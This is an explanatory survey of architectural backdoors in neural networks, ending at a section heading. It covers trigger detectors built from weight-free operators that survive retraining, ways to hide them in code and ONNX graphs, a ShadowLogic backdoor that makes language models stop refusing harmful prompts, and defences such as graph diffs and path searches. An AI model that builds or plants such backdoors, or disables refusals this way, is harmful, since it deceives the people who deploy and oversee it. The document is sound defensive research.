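# Detecting architectural backdoors in neural networks by graph inspection, fuzzing and partial formal verification

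## What an architectural backdoor is and why retraining does not remove it

An architectural backdoor is hidden behaviour that comes from the structure of a neural network, not from its training data or learned weights alone. The network handles ordinary inputs as its owner expects, but when an input contains a certain pattern or meets a certain condition, called the trigger, the output changes in a way that an attacker chose beforehand. Because the backdoor is part of the design, it remains even if the owner discards every learned weight and retrains the same design on clean data.

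Defenders can look for architectural backdoors in three main ways. Static graph inspection means examining the network's structure without running the model. Fuzzing means running the model on many generated inputs and watching for suspicious behaviour. Partial formal verification means proving mathematically that one kind of misbehaviour cannot occur within a limited set of inputs. How well each method works depends on what the backdoor takes as input, what route its signal follows through the network and how that signal reaches the output.

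### Data, weights and structure

A neural network has an architecture, which fixes the calculations and their order, and weights, a large set of numbers that training adjusts. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (Childress, Collyer and Knapp, 2025), a survey from the Alan Turing Institute, sorts backdoors by whether the attacker interferes with the training data, the weights or the architecture.

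An attacker can poison the data by adding the trigger to some of the training images, often with false labels, so that the model learns to connect the two. An attacker can also edit the weights of a trained model directly, which no longer takes much specialist skill. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) describes experiments in which a general-purpose language model was given another model's weights and a written instruction, and returned edited weights with a working backdoor, largely without loss of normal performance. Both attacks put the backdoor in the weights, so retraining from scratch, which starts from random weights, removes it but would not remove a backdoor in the architecture.

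To see why, it helps to write the model as a computational graph. The nodes are operators, such as a convolution, an addition or a comparison, and the edges are the arrays of numbers that pass between them. Many developers store these graphs in ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), an open file format with a standard list of operators. In the ONNX introduction, a linear regression has two nodes, one that multiplies the input by the coefficients and one that adds a bias. The coefficients are the same for every input, so the file stores them as constants, called initializers. An edge exists wherever a node lists an earlier node's output as an input. The ONNX specification forbids cycles, so numbers flow in one direction from input to output. ONNX is an intermediate representation, a form of the model between its source code and the machine code that runs.

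### A toy gate

Take an image classifier and nine pixels in one corner of the image, each with a brightness between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier computes a score for every class and chooses the class with the highest score. Now suppose that someone has added a few operators to its graph. They sum the nine pixels to a number s, subtract 8.5, and apply ReLU, a very common operator that replaces negative numbers with zero:

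g = ReLU(s − 8.5)

Another operator multiplies g by a large constant M, and a final one adds the result to the score of one class, t. The part that computes g is the trigger detector. The multiplication and addition are the payload, which changes the output when the detector fires.

The sum s is at most 9. If the corner is completely white, g is 0.5, and with M = 1000 the score of class t rises by 500. If eight of the pixels are white and the ninth has a brightness of 0.4, s is 8.4, so g is exactly zero and every score is the same as in a model without the gate. The gate uses only ordinary arithmetic operators, like those in any image classifier.

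What does retraining do to this gate? Write θ for all the trainable weights and z(x; θ) for the ordinary score of class t on an image x. With the gate in place the score is

z(x; θ) + M · g(x)

Training measures how the error changes with each number in θ and adjusts that number slightly to reduce the error. But g(x) does not contain θ. The threshold 8.5 and the multiplier M are constants in the model's definition, so neither training nor resetting θ to random values changes them. If no training image has a corner with s above 8.5, then g is zero on the whole training set, and the error depends on θ exactly as it would in a clean model, so training arrives at the same weights.

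The new weights will produce different scores, and M has to be large enough to outweigh them. If no ordinary score is larger than B in absolute value, a white corner forces class t whenever 0.5M is more than 2B. With M = 1000, this holds for any B below 250.

Retraining can cancel the toy gate if white corners are common in the training data. Suppose the owner trains on product photographs with white backgrounds. The gate then fires constantly during training, on images with many different labels. The owner would probably notice the errors. Even if they didn't, training can adjust the weights to lower the score of class t whenever the corner is white, which cancels the gate. An additive backdoor of this kind is therefore safe from retraining only if its trigger is rare in the training data. A defender is also unlikely to find a rare trigger by testing the model with ordinary images.

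An exported ONNX file stores the learned weights as initializers, and it can store the 8.5 and the M the same way. Finding a number stored as a constant is therefore not evidence that an attacker put it there.

### What the attacker controls

*Architectural Neural Backdoors from First Principles* (Langford, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) assumes an attacker who can change only the file that defines the model's architecture. The victim finds this file online, trains the model on their own machines with their own data and, if it performs well on their own test set, compiles it to a graph format such as ONNX and deploys it. The victim also looks through the definition for obvious violations, such as an "if" statement that checks for one specific input, scans saved model files with security tools, and runs the model in a sandbox so that stray code cannot take over the computer. The attacker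 therefore has to build the backdoor from common machine-learning components, arranged so that they barely affect accuracy.

Their example is a camera system that reads licence plates on a private road. A driver who wants to avoid detection publishes a model whose architecture makes it output a wrong number when a certain sticker is next to the plate. The road's operator downloads the model and adapts it to local conditions, but the sticker still makes it misread the plate.

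Langford and colleagues point out that people routinely copy architectures and rarely check them. ResNet18, a standard image classifier, differs between the PyTorch hub, the original paper and a popular community version, so a deviation from the published design does not look suspicious. This is a good argument that attackers have an opportunity to insert a backdoor, but it does not show how often anyone has done so.

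### The checkerboard backdoor

*Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) introduced the first architectural backdoor in the sense used here. The paper explains the design on AlexNet, an older image classifier. AlexNet's convolutional layers extract features from the image, a pooling layer shrinks the resulting feature map to a fixed size, and the final fully connected layers turn the features into class scores. The backdoored version replaces the pooling layer with a modified one that also receives the input image directly. The attacker needs this extra connection because, without knowing the future weights, they cannot know what a trigger will look like after several convolutional layers.

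Their first attempt responded to a white patch of three by three pixels, but like the toy gate, it could also respond to unrelated white areas. The improved version responded to a small checkerboard. One branch of the detector gives large values where a region contains white pixels, another does the same for black pixels, and the detector multiplies the two. The product is large only where both colours occur within the same small region, which is much less common in photographs than a plain white area. The network adds this product to the features it passes to the final layers, where a large enough value outweighs all the other features.

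Bober-Irizar and colleagues compared the checkerboard backdoor with two attacks that change only the weights. BadNets poisons the training data, and Handcrafted edits the weights of a trained model. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, they trained a model 50 times with each attack and kept the best result, as an attacker who controls training could. A clean model classified 81.4% of images correctly without the trigger and 77.8% with it. The model with the architectural backdoor scored 80.2% without the trigger and 10.0% with it, the same as guessing. BadNets worked about as well (81.2% and 10.1%), and Handcrafted somewhat worse (77.0% and 19.6%). The architectural attack was therefore no more dangerous than poisoned data to a victim who uses the model as delivered.

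The difference appeared once the victim changed the weights. In one experiment, the victim fine-tuned a German traffic sign model on a smaller set of Belgian signs. The Handcrafted backdoor disappeared after one pass through the new data and BadNets faded more slowly, but the architectural backdoor remained. In the harder test, the attackers prepared a VGG-11 network on CIFAR-10, and the victim reset all its weights and trained it from scratch to recognise the faces of twelve celebrities. The trigger then had no more effect on the BadNets and Handcrafted models than on a clean model. It still reduced the architecturally backdoored model's accuracy to chance, a drop given as eightfold in one part of the paper and tenfold in another. In the paper's printed examples, that model identified every face with the trigger as Will Smith. Retraining on CIFAR-10 and on the German traffic signs gave broadly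 similar results.

The signal entered before the final layers, so the class it favoured depended on the weights those layers happened to learn, and nobody had chosen Will Smith. The backdoor also reduced ordinary accuracy by an amount the paper calls modest, and an owner with a clean version for comparison might have noticed the drop.

From these experiments Bober-Irizar and colleagues derived three requirements for an architectural backdoor. Each is also something that a defender can look for.

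The first is a direct link from the input to the output. In the 2022 preprint, this path must contain no trainable weights that could cancel the trigger. The version that Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues presented at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2023 relaxes this requirement, which is necessary because the signal in their own design still passes through trainable layers before it reaches the output. The looser link is enough if the detector seldom fires by accident during training. If it fires often, the weights can learn a second function equal to the backdoor and subtract it. Detectors that took their input from deeper inside the network failed consistently, because convolutional filters end up in different positions after each training run, even on the same data.

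Second, the detector must not depend on the weights, so that it works whatever the rest of the network has learned. The toy gate meets this requirement because it has no trainable parameters.

The third, asymmetry, applies only to attackers who want a particular wrong answer. The last layer of nearly all classifiers treats the classes alike, so an attacker whose signal enters before that layer cannot know in advance which class it will favour. The preprint therefore offered only an untargeted attack. For the CVPR version, the researchers connected the signal to a single output, much as the toy gate does. After retraining from scratch, the trigger produced whichever class they had picked 100% of the time. They still preferred the untargeted design because an unusual output layer is much easier to spot by eye.

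### Detectors for any pattern

Langford and colleagues list four limits of the checkerboard design: it fired only some of the time, training could disable it, it used operations that ONNX did not support, and it offered no method for detecting other patterns. Their own design uses NAND gates, which are logic elements from digital electronics that output 0 only when both inputs are 1. Any other logical function can be built from NAND gates alone. Langford and colleagues showed that a handful of standard operators without weights can behave as a NAND gate. Chains of these gates can recognise an arbitrary pattern, and no amount of training changes their output for a given input.

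Keeping a list of forbidden gate constructions is impractical because there are too many of them. When Langford and colleagues searched at random for NAND gates made of four operations, they found 1,067 exact ones and 7,709 that were nearly exact, and the number grows quickly with more operations. The added logic also doesn't appear in the machine-learning framework's summary of the model's modules, so someone has to inspect the code or the graph itself to find it.

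Langford and colleagues call a detection "faint" when the detector's output is close to the intended value but doesn't reach it. They found that an attacker can sharpen many faint detectors into nearly perfect ones, and that even unsharpened ones do little harm to the model. In one test, they trained a clean ResNet18 to 92.96% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and loaded its weights into backdoored versions with detectors of varying quality. Accuracy stayed within about 0.1 percentage points of the original in all cases but one, where it fell by 2.2 points. Training a model with a faint detector does produce different weights from those of a clean model, but an owner would need a clean model trained in the same way to notice the difference.

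Perfect detectors leave no such trace. When the researchers fixed all sources of randomness and trained a model with and without the backdoor, the weights were identical to the last bit. This matches the toy calculation for a gate that stays at zero on the training data.

Langford and colleagues also removed the weak spot of the additive design. Let f(x) be the scores of the ordinary classifier and d(x) a detector that equals 1 when the trigger is present and 0 in almost every other case. The backdoored classifier computes

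f(x) · (1 − d(x))

When the trigger is present, every score becomes zero whatever the weights are, so there is no constant M that large scores could outweigh. Including triggered images in the training set does not help either, because their output doesn't depend on the weights and so they produce no gradient to update them. This is why the paper can call the backdoor's survival provable.

The proof covers changes to the weights within a fixed structure, but not changes to the structure itself. Langford and colleagues tested one such structural change as a defence. Their "weight sandbox" puts a small trainable layer in front of the model and another behind it. Training these layers alters the image before it reaches the detector, so the attacker's trigger may no longer match. In their tests this disrupted the backdoors with only minor loss of accuracy. In the toy gate, if the new front layer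 happens to scale all brightness values by 0.9, s can never exceed 8.1 and the gate never fires. But if the layer happens to invert the image, the gate fires on a black corner instead of a white one. The mechanism is still in the graph, and the defender no longer knows what triggers it.

### How the signal travels

Langford and colleagues sort architectural backdoors into twelve types along three dimensions. One dimension is whether the backdoor detects the trigger with operators alone or also uses stored constants. Either way, the detector must take as input values whose meaning the attacker can predict without knowing the weights. The raw image qualifies, as do the outputs of a frozen, pretrained component and the final class scores, and one of their examples uses only the class scores. This widens the 2022 rule, which required the detector to start from the input image.

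Another dimension is the signal's route. On a *separate path*, the signal bypasses the network's ordinary layers and rejoins the network later, as in the toy gate. On a *shared path*, the ordinary layers carry the signal, for instance because the detector has altered the image they process. An *interleaved path* joins and leaves the ordinary computation several times and has several detectors that form the full detector only in combination. The last dimension is how the signal re-enters the network, which determines whether the attacker can force a chosen class or only corrupt the output.

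The researchers built all twelve types and trained them on CIFAR-10, with the checkerboard as the trigger. Each reached an attack success rate of 100%, meaning that every triggered image gave the attacker the intended result, and none reduced ordinary accuracy. They differed in their cost:

| Path of the signal | Added running time | Added lines of code |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 4.3% to 6.0% | 6 to 9 |
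| Shared, untargeted | 3.5% to 4.4% | 6 to 8 |
| Shared, targeted | 4.5% with constants, 11,380% without | more than 100 |
| Interleaved | 6.2% to 8.0% | 15 to 22 |

For most types, the extra time is small enough to pass for an inefficient implementation. A targeted attack on a shared path takes longer because its signal has to resemble genuine evidence for the chosen class in the later layers, which gets harder as the data gets more complex. Interleaved paths take only a little more time than separate ones, and Langford and colleagues consider them potentially very difficult to detect. These results come from one trigger and one set of small images, so they give limited support for general claims about performance. The argument about retraining does not depend on these results, because it follows from the detector having no weights.

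Childress and colleagues describe several points at which an attacker can insert such a structure. The attacker can put it in the architecture's source code, as in the threat model above, or in an automated search that designs architectures. The attacker can also add it later, when a tool exports the trained model to a format such as ONNX or compiles the model into machine code. *ShadowLogic* (2025) demonstrated a late insertion by changing the graph of an existing language model without changing its weights, and *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* (2026) extends the threat to models that process both images and text. If the insertion happens during export or compilation, reading the source code will not reveal it.

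## How well people and language models spot a backdoor in model code

Anyone who reads the source code of an architecture has a chance to find a backdoor that an attacker put there. Two small user studies tested whether people who work with machine learning do find it, first when they suspect nothing and then after a warning. In one study, the researchers also showed the code to two language models.

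### Eleven participants and six backdoored networks

For their study, Langford and colleagues wrote new backdoors for six well-known image models and designed them to be hard to find. They recruited 11 people from a university computer science department: five undergraduates, one graduate and five PhD candidates. The participants read the Python code in PyCharm, an editor that highlights code and displays warnings.

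In the first part, the participants did not know about the backdoors. They had one minute to review the code of each of two different networks, then chose the one they preferred and gave a short reason. Of their 55 choices, 36 involved one network with a backdoor, and participants chose that network in 12 of the 36 (33%).

This figure is hard to interpret because the two networks in each pair had different designs. Nobody chose the backdoored GoogLeNet or MobileNetV2, but four out of five people preferred the backdoored Swin Transformer to the clean network it was paired with. Choices between two clean networks could be just as lopsided. All ten people who compared MobileNetV3 with ViT chose ViT. Nobody compared a backdoored network with a clean version of itself, so the effect of the backdoor on these choices is unknown.

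Participants mostly said they chose a network for its simplicity, its coding style or their familiarity with it. Suspicion was the main reason for five of the 36 choices that involved a backdoor and for none of the other 19. A few people may have sensed that something was wrong, but the numbers are too small to tell. According to Langford and colleagues, the few who remarked on a backdoor usually ignored it as a part of the network they didn't fully understand.

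In the second part, the researchers explained what architectural backdoors do and said that the code might contain one. Participants then had two minutes with each network to point out anything suspicious. They identified the backdoor in 11 of 30 viewings of backdoored networks, or 37%. (The paper's table gives the total as 10, although its rows add up to 11, and the text reports 10 out of 55, which includes viewings of clean networks.) Participants had little confidence in about half of their correct identifications.

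Detection rates varied greatly between networks. Participants found the backdoors in ConvNeXt and EfficientNetV2 in eight out of 11 viewings, but found those in the other four networks in only three out of 19. The overall rate of 37% therefore depends on how often each network was shown. Seven of the eight people who looked for the GoogLeNet backdoor, which reads only the network's final class scores, missed it. In the Swin Transformer, the researchers had replaced some of the letters "x" with Cyrillic and Coptic letters that look the same. PyCharm warned about these characters, but only one person in six identified the backdoor.

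Childress and colleagues wrongly describe the 37% as the share of "professional reviewers" who noticed the backdoor. The participants came from a university department, and the percentage is of viewings, not people. The 11 successes could therefore belong to a few attentive participants or be spread over all of them.

### What people flagged instead

Participants also flagged harmless code in 10 of the 25 viewings of clean networks. They most often suspected standard code that downloads pretrained weights from a link, followed by code that rescales the input image with fixed numbers. They also suspected weight initialisation, function arguments and random number generators.

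Some of these suspicions are reasonable. Langford and colleagues point out that a downloaded weights file can itself contain a backdoor. But harmless models also contain many unexplained numbers. One common implementation of MobileNetV3, for example, consists largely of a table of them.

Participants were only 1.5 to 2 times as likely to flag something in a backdoored network as in a clean one. The table implies that they flagged at least one component in 18 to 24 of the 30 viewings of backdoored networks (60% to 80%), compared with 40% of the viewings of clean networks. The figure for backdoored networks is a range because the table does not show how often someone flagged both the backdoor and something harmless in the same network. If one model in a thousand had a backdoor, a flag from such a reviewer would raise the probability to about two in a thousand at most.

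Langford and colleagues describe their results as anecdotal. They chose to cover many architectures with few people, and an interviewer collected the answers in conversation and may have influenced them.

### Clean and backdoored versions of the same file

The July 2026 study *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering* followed the same two-part procedure but let participants compare clean and backdoored versions of the same model's code. Its 14 participants were a master's student, ten PhD students and three people from industry. Each received four files, covering both versions of the code for Qwen3-VL, which answers questions about images, and for BLIP, which matches images with text. The backdoor changed about 1% to 1.5% of the original file and was written in the style of the surrounding code.

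Participants first had 15 minutes to read the files, choose the version of each model they preferred and explain why. Eight of the 14 preferred the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten preferred the backdoored BLIP. They mentioned the code's style, its apparent modularity, how it imported other modules and what looked like added features, but nobody raised a security concern.

These preferences do not show that the backdoor made the code more attractive. Eight out of 14 is close to an even split, and if all 14 people had chosen by coin toss, ten or more would have picked the backdoored BLIP about 9% of the time. It is more informative that nobody raised a security concern, since all 14 had read both backdoored files.

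The researchers then told participants that the files might contain an architectural backdoor, described in general terms how it would behave, and gave them another five minutes to mark suspicious lines. One person identified the mechanism in Qwen3-VL, and nobody identified the one in BLIP. Several instead marked harmless code, which the researchers describe only broadly as standard model operations and architectural blocks that the participants did not recognise.

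A sample of 14 is small enough for chance to affect the result substantially. If one practitioner in ten could find the BLIP backdoor under these conditions, a random group of 14 would still have about a 23% chance of including nobody who could find it. According to the study's own account of its limitations, the results should not be read as detection rates for practitioners in general.

Participants had only the relevant files to read, which made their task easier than that of a real reviewer, who might have to search a whole repository and its dependencies. But they had little more than a minute per file after the warning, and they were asked to read the code, not to run experiments on it. The first part of each study fairly imitates a developer glancing at code before using it. The second part is much shorter than a professional security audit, so neither study shows what an expert could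 find in a day.

The two studies also scored success differently. Langford and colleagues counted a participant who pointed to the backdoor with low confidence as a success. The vision-language study counted correct identification of the mechanism, and it does not report whether anyone else marked the right lines without understanding them. Comparing 11 successes in 30 viewings with one in 28 is therefore misleading. Someone who only finds the right lines odd still gives a colleague a place to look. If they can also name the trigger, the defender can test that claim by running the model.

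*Backdooring Neural Code Search* (2023) used a design that would make such results easier to interpret. It studied triggers inserted into short pieces of code to attack a code search model. Annotators labelled 100 snippets, 25 of which contained a trigger, as clean or poisoned, and a majority vote of three people decided each label. This yields both precision, the share of flagged snippets that contained a trigger, and recall, the share of triggers that people found. For one earlier attack, the score combining the two was between 0.87 and 0.98 out of 1, so people can reliably find badly hidden triggers.

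### Language models as reviewers

On 21 January 2024, Langford and colleagues gave the six backdoored networks from their study, along with clean versions of ResNet and ViT, to two free chatbots, ChatGPT (running GPT-3.5) and Google's Bard. They used three prompts. In one, they asked whether anything in the architecture was suspicious, and in another, they asked the chatbot to identify a backdoor in it. In the longest, they defined architectural backdoors, included an example from the security literature and then asked whether anything in the code could be one.

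| Backdoored network | People: found / viewings | GPT-3.5: found / prompts | Bard: found / prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 0 / 1 | 1 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
| ConvNeXt | 4 / 6 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| EfficientNetV2 | 4 / 5 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| GoogLeNet | 1 / 8 | 0 / 3 | 1 / 3 |
| MobileNetV2 | 1 / 4 | 0 / 3 | 2 / 3 |
| Swin Transformer | 1 / 6 | 0 / 3 | 0 / 3 |
| All | 11 / 30 (37%) | 1 / 18 (6%) | 8 / 18 (44%) |

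Only Bard outperformed the human participants, and by a small margin, although the paper's abstract claims that language models outperform humans at this task. In six more answers, Bard missed the backdoor but wrote something that the researchers thought would help an expert find it. GPT-3.5 did much worse than the participants. In one case it pointed out characters that only looked like the usual letters and suggested they might be a typo.

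Asking an open question about whether anything looked suspicious produced the most false alarms. GPT-3.5 named 59 harmless components across the eight networks and Bard named 23, and both criticised parts of the two clean networks. When the prompt asked for a backdoor directly, GPT-3.5 named no harmless components and Bard named nine, none of them in a clean network. The longest prompt did not help, as Bard found only two backdoors and twice refused to answer, while GPT-3.5 found none.

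Both chatbots are long out of date, so these scores are weak evidence of what current models can do. Much of the newer evidence on language models as reviewers comes from ordinary software. In a pilot study for *MalTotal* (2026), a system that searches code repositories for malware, researchers tested whether DeepSeek-V3 understood malicious code by asking it to explain samples in five programming languages. All the samples were malicious, so the study could not measure false alarms, which were frequent in the 2024 experiment.

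False alarms have become a practical problem for software maintainers. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) reports that the curl project closed its bug bounty programme after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5%. In the paper's own experiments, more than 80 language-model agents, including some explicitly instructed to challenge the claim, unanimously endorsed a report of a serious but nonexistent flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library.

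*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents should replace human inspection of code, but it concedes several weaknesses. An unsure human reviewer will typically say so, while a language model may approve a defect without comment. If the same family of models writes and reviews the code, the reviewer may miss the kind of flaw that the writer tends to produce. An attacker can also hide instructions to the reviewing model in the code itself. The paper's main remedy for missed defects is to approve a change only when several independent agents, possibly based on different models, agree. The OpenSSL case casts doubt on the value of such agreement, although there the agents agreed on a false alarm rather than a missed defect.

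*Refute-or-Promote* reports that a single empirical test, rather than better arguments between agents, exposed its most instructive failure. Suspected architectural backdoors can also be tested empirically if the reviewer, human or machine, names a specific trigger. The defender can add that trigger to some inputs and see whether the output changes. A vague warning about unusual code doesn't give the defender a trigger to test.

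Reviewers may also do better if they have less to read. *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a tool that looks for backdoors in new releases of ordinary software. The releases in its worst-case test differed from earlier ones by about 1,600 to 2.1 million lines. Lily reduced this to an average of 12 lines or fewer for each program, and every report included code that revealed the backdoor.

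Langford and colleagues propose a rule with a similar purpose for reading neural network code. A trigger detector needs values that the attacker can interpret without knowing the weights, so a reviewer can focus on the few places where the code handles such values and trace those values to the trainable layers. In the vision-language files, this rule would lead a reviewer to a layer deep inside the model that also receives the raw input tokens. Neither user study tested whether people who know the rule find more backdoors.

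## Automated inspection of the model graph

A reviewer who follows Langford and colleagues' rule has to trace values through the code by hand. A program can trace them on the exported graph, which lists every operation explicitly, and can check all the nodes instead of the few a reader notices. Childress and colleagues regard such static inspection as a low-effort first line of defence that finds obvious backdoors but often misses obfuscated or deeply interleaved ones. The inspection's usefulness depends on what the defender can compare the graph with and on whether the model changes afterwards.

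### Parsing, comparing and listing operators

The tool first parses the file into a list of nodes, each with its operator, inputs, outputs and settings. Some ONNX operators contain graphs of their own, which the tool must also read. An If node, for example, holds one graph to run when its condition is true and another to run when it is false. The tool then normalises the result, rewriting it in a standard form that removes unimportant differences. It renumbers the edges, deletes operators that pass their input on unchanged, and precomputes any calculation that involves only constants.

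If the defender has a trusted reference graph, the tool can now produce a graph diff, a list of every difference between that graph and the model's. For the toy gate, which raises the score of class t when nine corner pixels are white, the diff would list six new operators: a slice that cuts out the nine pixels, a sum, a subtraction, a ReLU, a multiplication and an addition. It would also show that the class scores come from the addition instead of the last ordinary layer. The defender learns this without knowing the trigger or recognising the operators as a gate.

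A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, gives a quicker comparison. The 2025 paper *ShadowLogic* recommends hashing the full graph, because a hash of the weights alone does not cover added nodes. It also proposes a public registry of hashes for trusted releases, and automatic graph diffs whenever a company redeploys a model. A matching hash shows that the graph is the one somebody registered, but if the hashes differ, the defender still needs the diff to see what changed.

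Without a reference, the tool can check the operators against an allow-list of those that a model of this type normally uses. A ResNet classifier needs little more than convolutions, additions, ReLUs, pooling and a final matrix multiplication, so a logical AND in its graph is worth inspecting. A list this short would also flag the toy gate's slice and subtraction, but a single convolution with fixed weights can do the slicing, summing and subtracting, and every such list includes convolutions. An allow-list also checks only operator names. Childress and colleagues describe attacks in which someone with access to the compiler or its libraries replaces a standard operator with a modified version, so the graph contains the expected name and the malicious code is outside the graph.

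Pattern search looks for suspicious combinations of operators, usually a comparison whose result later selects one of two values through an If node, a selection operator or a multiplication by 0 or 1. Commercial scanners look for structures of this kind. JFrog's *ONNX model with architectural backdoor causing unexpected outputs* lists hidden layers that activate under specific conditions, structures that bypass key computations, and conditional execution paths. Palo Alto Networks' *PAIT ONNX 200* describes a path that stays inactive until a trigger appears.

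The toy gate compares values using a subtraction and a ReLU, not a comparison operator. An ordinary classifier also has a constant offset followed by a ReLU after nearly every convolution, so a pattern broad enough to match the gate would match most of the network, unless the tool can also determine whether the constants were learned during training.

### Searching for paths without learned weights

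A more selective check is to look for a direct link from input to output, the first of Bober-Irizar and colleagues' requirements. In their 2022 preprint, they propose rejecting every architecture with such a link. A tool can search for one by following the edges forward from the input, stopping at any operator that takes a learned weight as a direct input and continuing through all others. If it reaches the output, it has found a path that training cannot change.

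In a clean classifier, the search stops at the first convolution. In the version with the toy gate, a second route leads through the six added operators:

| Operator | Uses a learned weight | Range of the result |
|---|---|---|
| Slice out nine pixels | No | 0 to 1 each |
| Sum | No | 0 to 9 |
| Subtract 8.5 | No | −8.5 to 0.5 |
| ReLU | No | 0 to 0.5 |
| Multiply by M = 1000 | No | 0 to 500 |
| Add to the score of class t | No | 0 to 500 above the ordinary score |

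The last column comes from interval bound propagation, which calculates each operator's output range from its input ranges. Bober-Irizar and colleagues suggest using it to look for components whose outputs always stay within the same constant bounds. Retraining the model changes the ranges of the ordinary layers but not those of the gate. This matches their second requirement, that the detector not depend on the weights. The third requirement, asymmetry, appears in the final addition, which changes the score of only one class, so a tool can also check whether the last operators treat all classes alike.

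The search must distinguish learned numbers from fixed ones. The ONNX file alone may not show which are learned, so the tool should take the list of trainable parameters from the training code. If it instead treats the weights of every convolution as learned, an attacker can hide the gate's fixed numbers in a convolution, and the search will stop at that convolution.

A strict search also misses Bober-Irizar and colleagues' own checkerboard backdoor, because its signal passes through the trainable final layers. Even one trainable parameter on the toy gate's path would make the search miss the toy gate. A looser search would report any place where the raw input reaches a late part of the network without passing through a learned weight, so it would find the checkerboard detector at the modified pooling layer.

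The preprint's conclusion that simple heuristics can protect against these backdoors in practice looks too optimistic given Langford and colleagues' later designs. In one of them, the detector alters the image before the first convolution, so every route from input to output passes through all the ordinary layers. Neither the strict nor the looser search finds a separate path, and the only visible sign is some extra arithmetic where the graph would normally prepare the image. Other detectors read only the final class scores. To find these, the tool has to run a second search from the scores for unexpected logic between them and the output.

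### Harmless graphs that look suspicious

Many legitimate models contain the same structures. When a language model processes several texts at once, it pads the shorter ones with a special token and uses a mask to ignore that token. Some exported graphs compute the mask themselves by comparing each input token with the padding token's ID. This compares raw input with a stored constant, and the result blocks part of the calculation and reaches every layer without passing through a learned weight. Pattern search and the looser path search would both report it.

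Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to the few with the highest scores. A pattern search would also report this selection, but a path search normally would not, because the router computes its scores with learned weights.

Skip connections, which carry values past one or more layers, cause false alarms in the strict search for some models. Some image-denoising networks estimate the noise and subtract it from the input image, which creates a path from input to output without learned weights. A rule that rejects all such paths would reject these networks. The tool can reduce the false alarms by combining checks, since the denoiser's path carries the pixels unchanged, whereas the toy gate's path reduces nine pixels to one number and applies a threshold to it.

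A graph diff would avoid these ambiguities, but it requires a clean reference. If the attacker designed the architecture, the published graph already contains the backdoor and a diff against it is empty. Childress and colleagues recommend that developers keep an accurate specification of the intended architecture for later comparison. This helps a company that built its own model, but someone who downloads an unfamiliar one may have nothing to compare it with. An exact diff still shows every part of a detector that has been split into many small pieces, but each piece is harder to judge if the diff also contains hundreds of innocent changes.

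Such changes are common because export and optimisation tools rewrite graphs for speed. In an example from *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a model that computes ((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1) / √1.0 becomes one that computes 0.1x + 0.2, with fewer operators and different constants. Optimisers also make mistakes. *ShadowLogic* cites tests of the ONNX optimiser on more than 500 models, in which about 9.2% of the optimisations crashed or produced an invalid model and nearly 30% of the classification networks changed in accuracy. A defender can avoid many of these differences by exporting the trusted source again with the same exporter version and settings, and comparing the two exports before any optimisation.

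### ShadowLogic

The security company HiddenLayer (2024) announced ShadowLogic, a technique for adding a backdoor to a finished graph, in a press release on 10 October 2024. The company sells protection for AI systems, and its post demonstrates the technique without the controls or large test sets of an academic evaluation.

In the first example, HiddenLayer added a branch to a ResNet image classifier in ONNX format. The branch uses fixed colour thresholds to check whether any pixel is pure red, then adds a constant multiple of the result to the class scores. (The post gives the constant as 0, which would have no effect. HiddenLayer probably meant class number 0.) HiddenLayer tested the model on 11 photographs, each with and without a red square. The backdoored model gave all the originals the same labels as the clean model did, and labelled all the altered ones "tench", a kind of fish. The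 post doesn't give the model's accuracy on a standard test set or how often ordinary photographs contain a pixel red enough to trigger the branch.

The other examples use different triggers. A second ResNet backdoor checks the model's output and replaces "German shepherd" with "Pomeranian". In YOLO, which locates objects in video, the added logic removes the person from the model's detections whenever the model also detects a cup. In Phi-3, a small language model, a trigger word makes the model output a fixed phrase. The Phi-3 graph runs once for each new token and receives the user's prompt only on the first run, so the backdoor has to leave a marker in the cache, the stored values that the model passes from one run to the next.

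*ShadowLogic*, the company's 2025 paper on language models, describes a backdoor activated by a trigger phrase. When the phrase appears, the graph uses a fixed vector to change the model's activations, making the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On AdvBench, a set of harmful prompts, the attack success rate rose from 0% to 62% for Phi-3 and to 70% for Llama 3.2 3B. Running time increased by 1.2%.

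The table lists the checks that should reveal each backdoor, based on the published designs. Nobody has yet confirmed these deductions by running the checks on the actual files.

| Backdoor | Graph diff against the clean export | Operator allow-list | Strict path search from the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, red pixel | Yes | Yes, comparisons and AND | Yes |
| ResNet, dog breeds swapped | Yes | Depends on the operators used | No |
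| YOLO, person with a cup | Yes | Yes, an If node | No |
| Phi-3, fixed phrase | Yes | Unreliable, as masks use comparisons too | Yes |
| Phi-3 and Llama 3.2, no refusals | Yes | Only if the gate is an If node | Only through the cache |

The path search misses the dog-breed and YOLO backdoors because both start from the outputs of learned layers. In the refusal backdoor, the altered activations pass through further learned layers, which ends the search. But this backdoor also writes its marker into the cache, which is one of the graph's outputs. In a clean model, the prompt's tokens affect the cache only through learned weights, so a path from the tokens to the cache that uses no learned weights would be suspicious.

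The allow-list entry for the refusal backdoor is uncertain because the paper contradicts itself. The introduction says the attackers disguised the condition as a matrix multiplication, while the method section describes an If node. The paper acknowledges that the technique adds identifiable constants and control-flow nodes, and therefore recommends graph diffs. A diff is a strong defence when a third party has modified a model after its release and the original export is still available.

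The evidence that ShadowLogic survives further training is weaker than its publicity suggests. HiddenLayer's 2024 post claims that the backdoor persists through fine-tuning but reports no test. Childress and colleagues write that it survived full retraining on ImageNet, but the post contains no such experiment. The 2025 paper says that it did not test fine-tuning and refers to a follow-up about a network that identifies people, Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*. HiddenLayer claims there that a compromised model remains compromised across conversions and modifications. This is plausible for fixed operators, for the same reason that the toy gate survives, but it is still the vendor's own claim.

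### ImpNet: a branch added by the compiler

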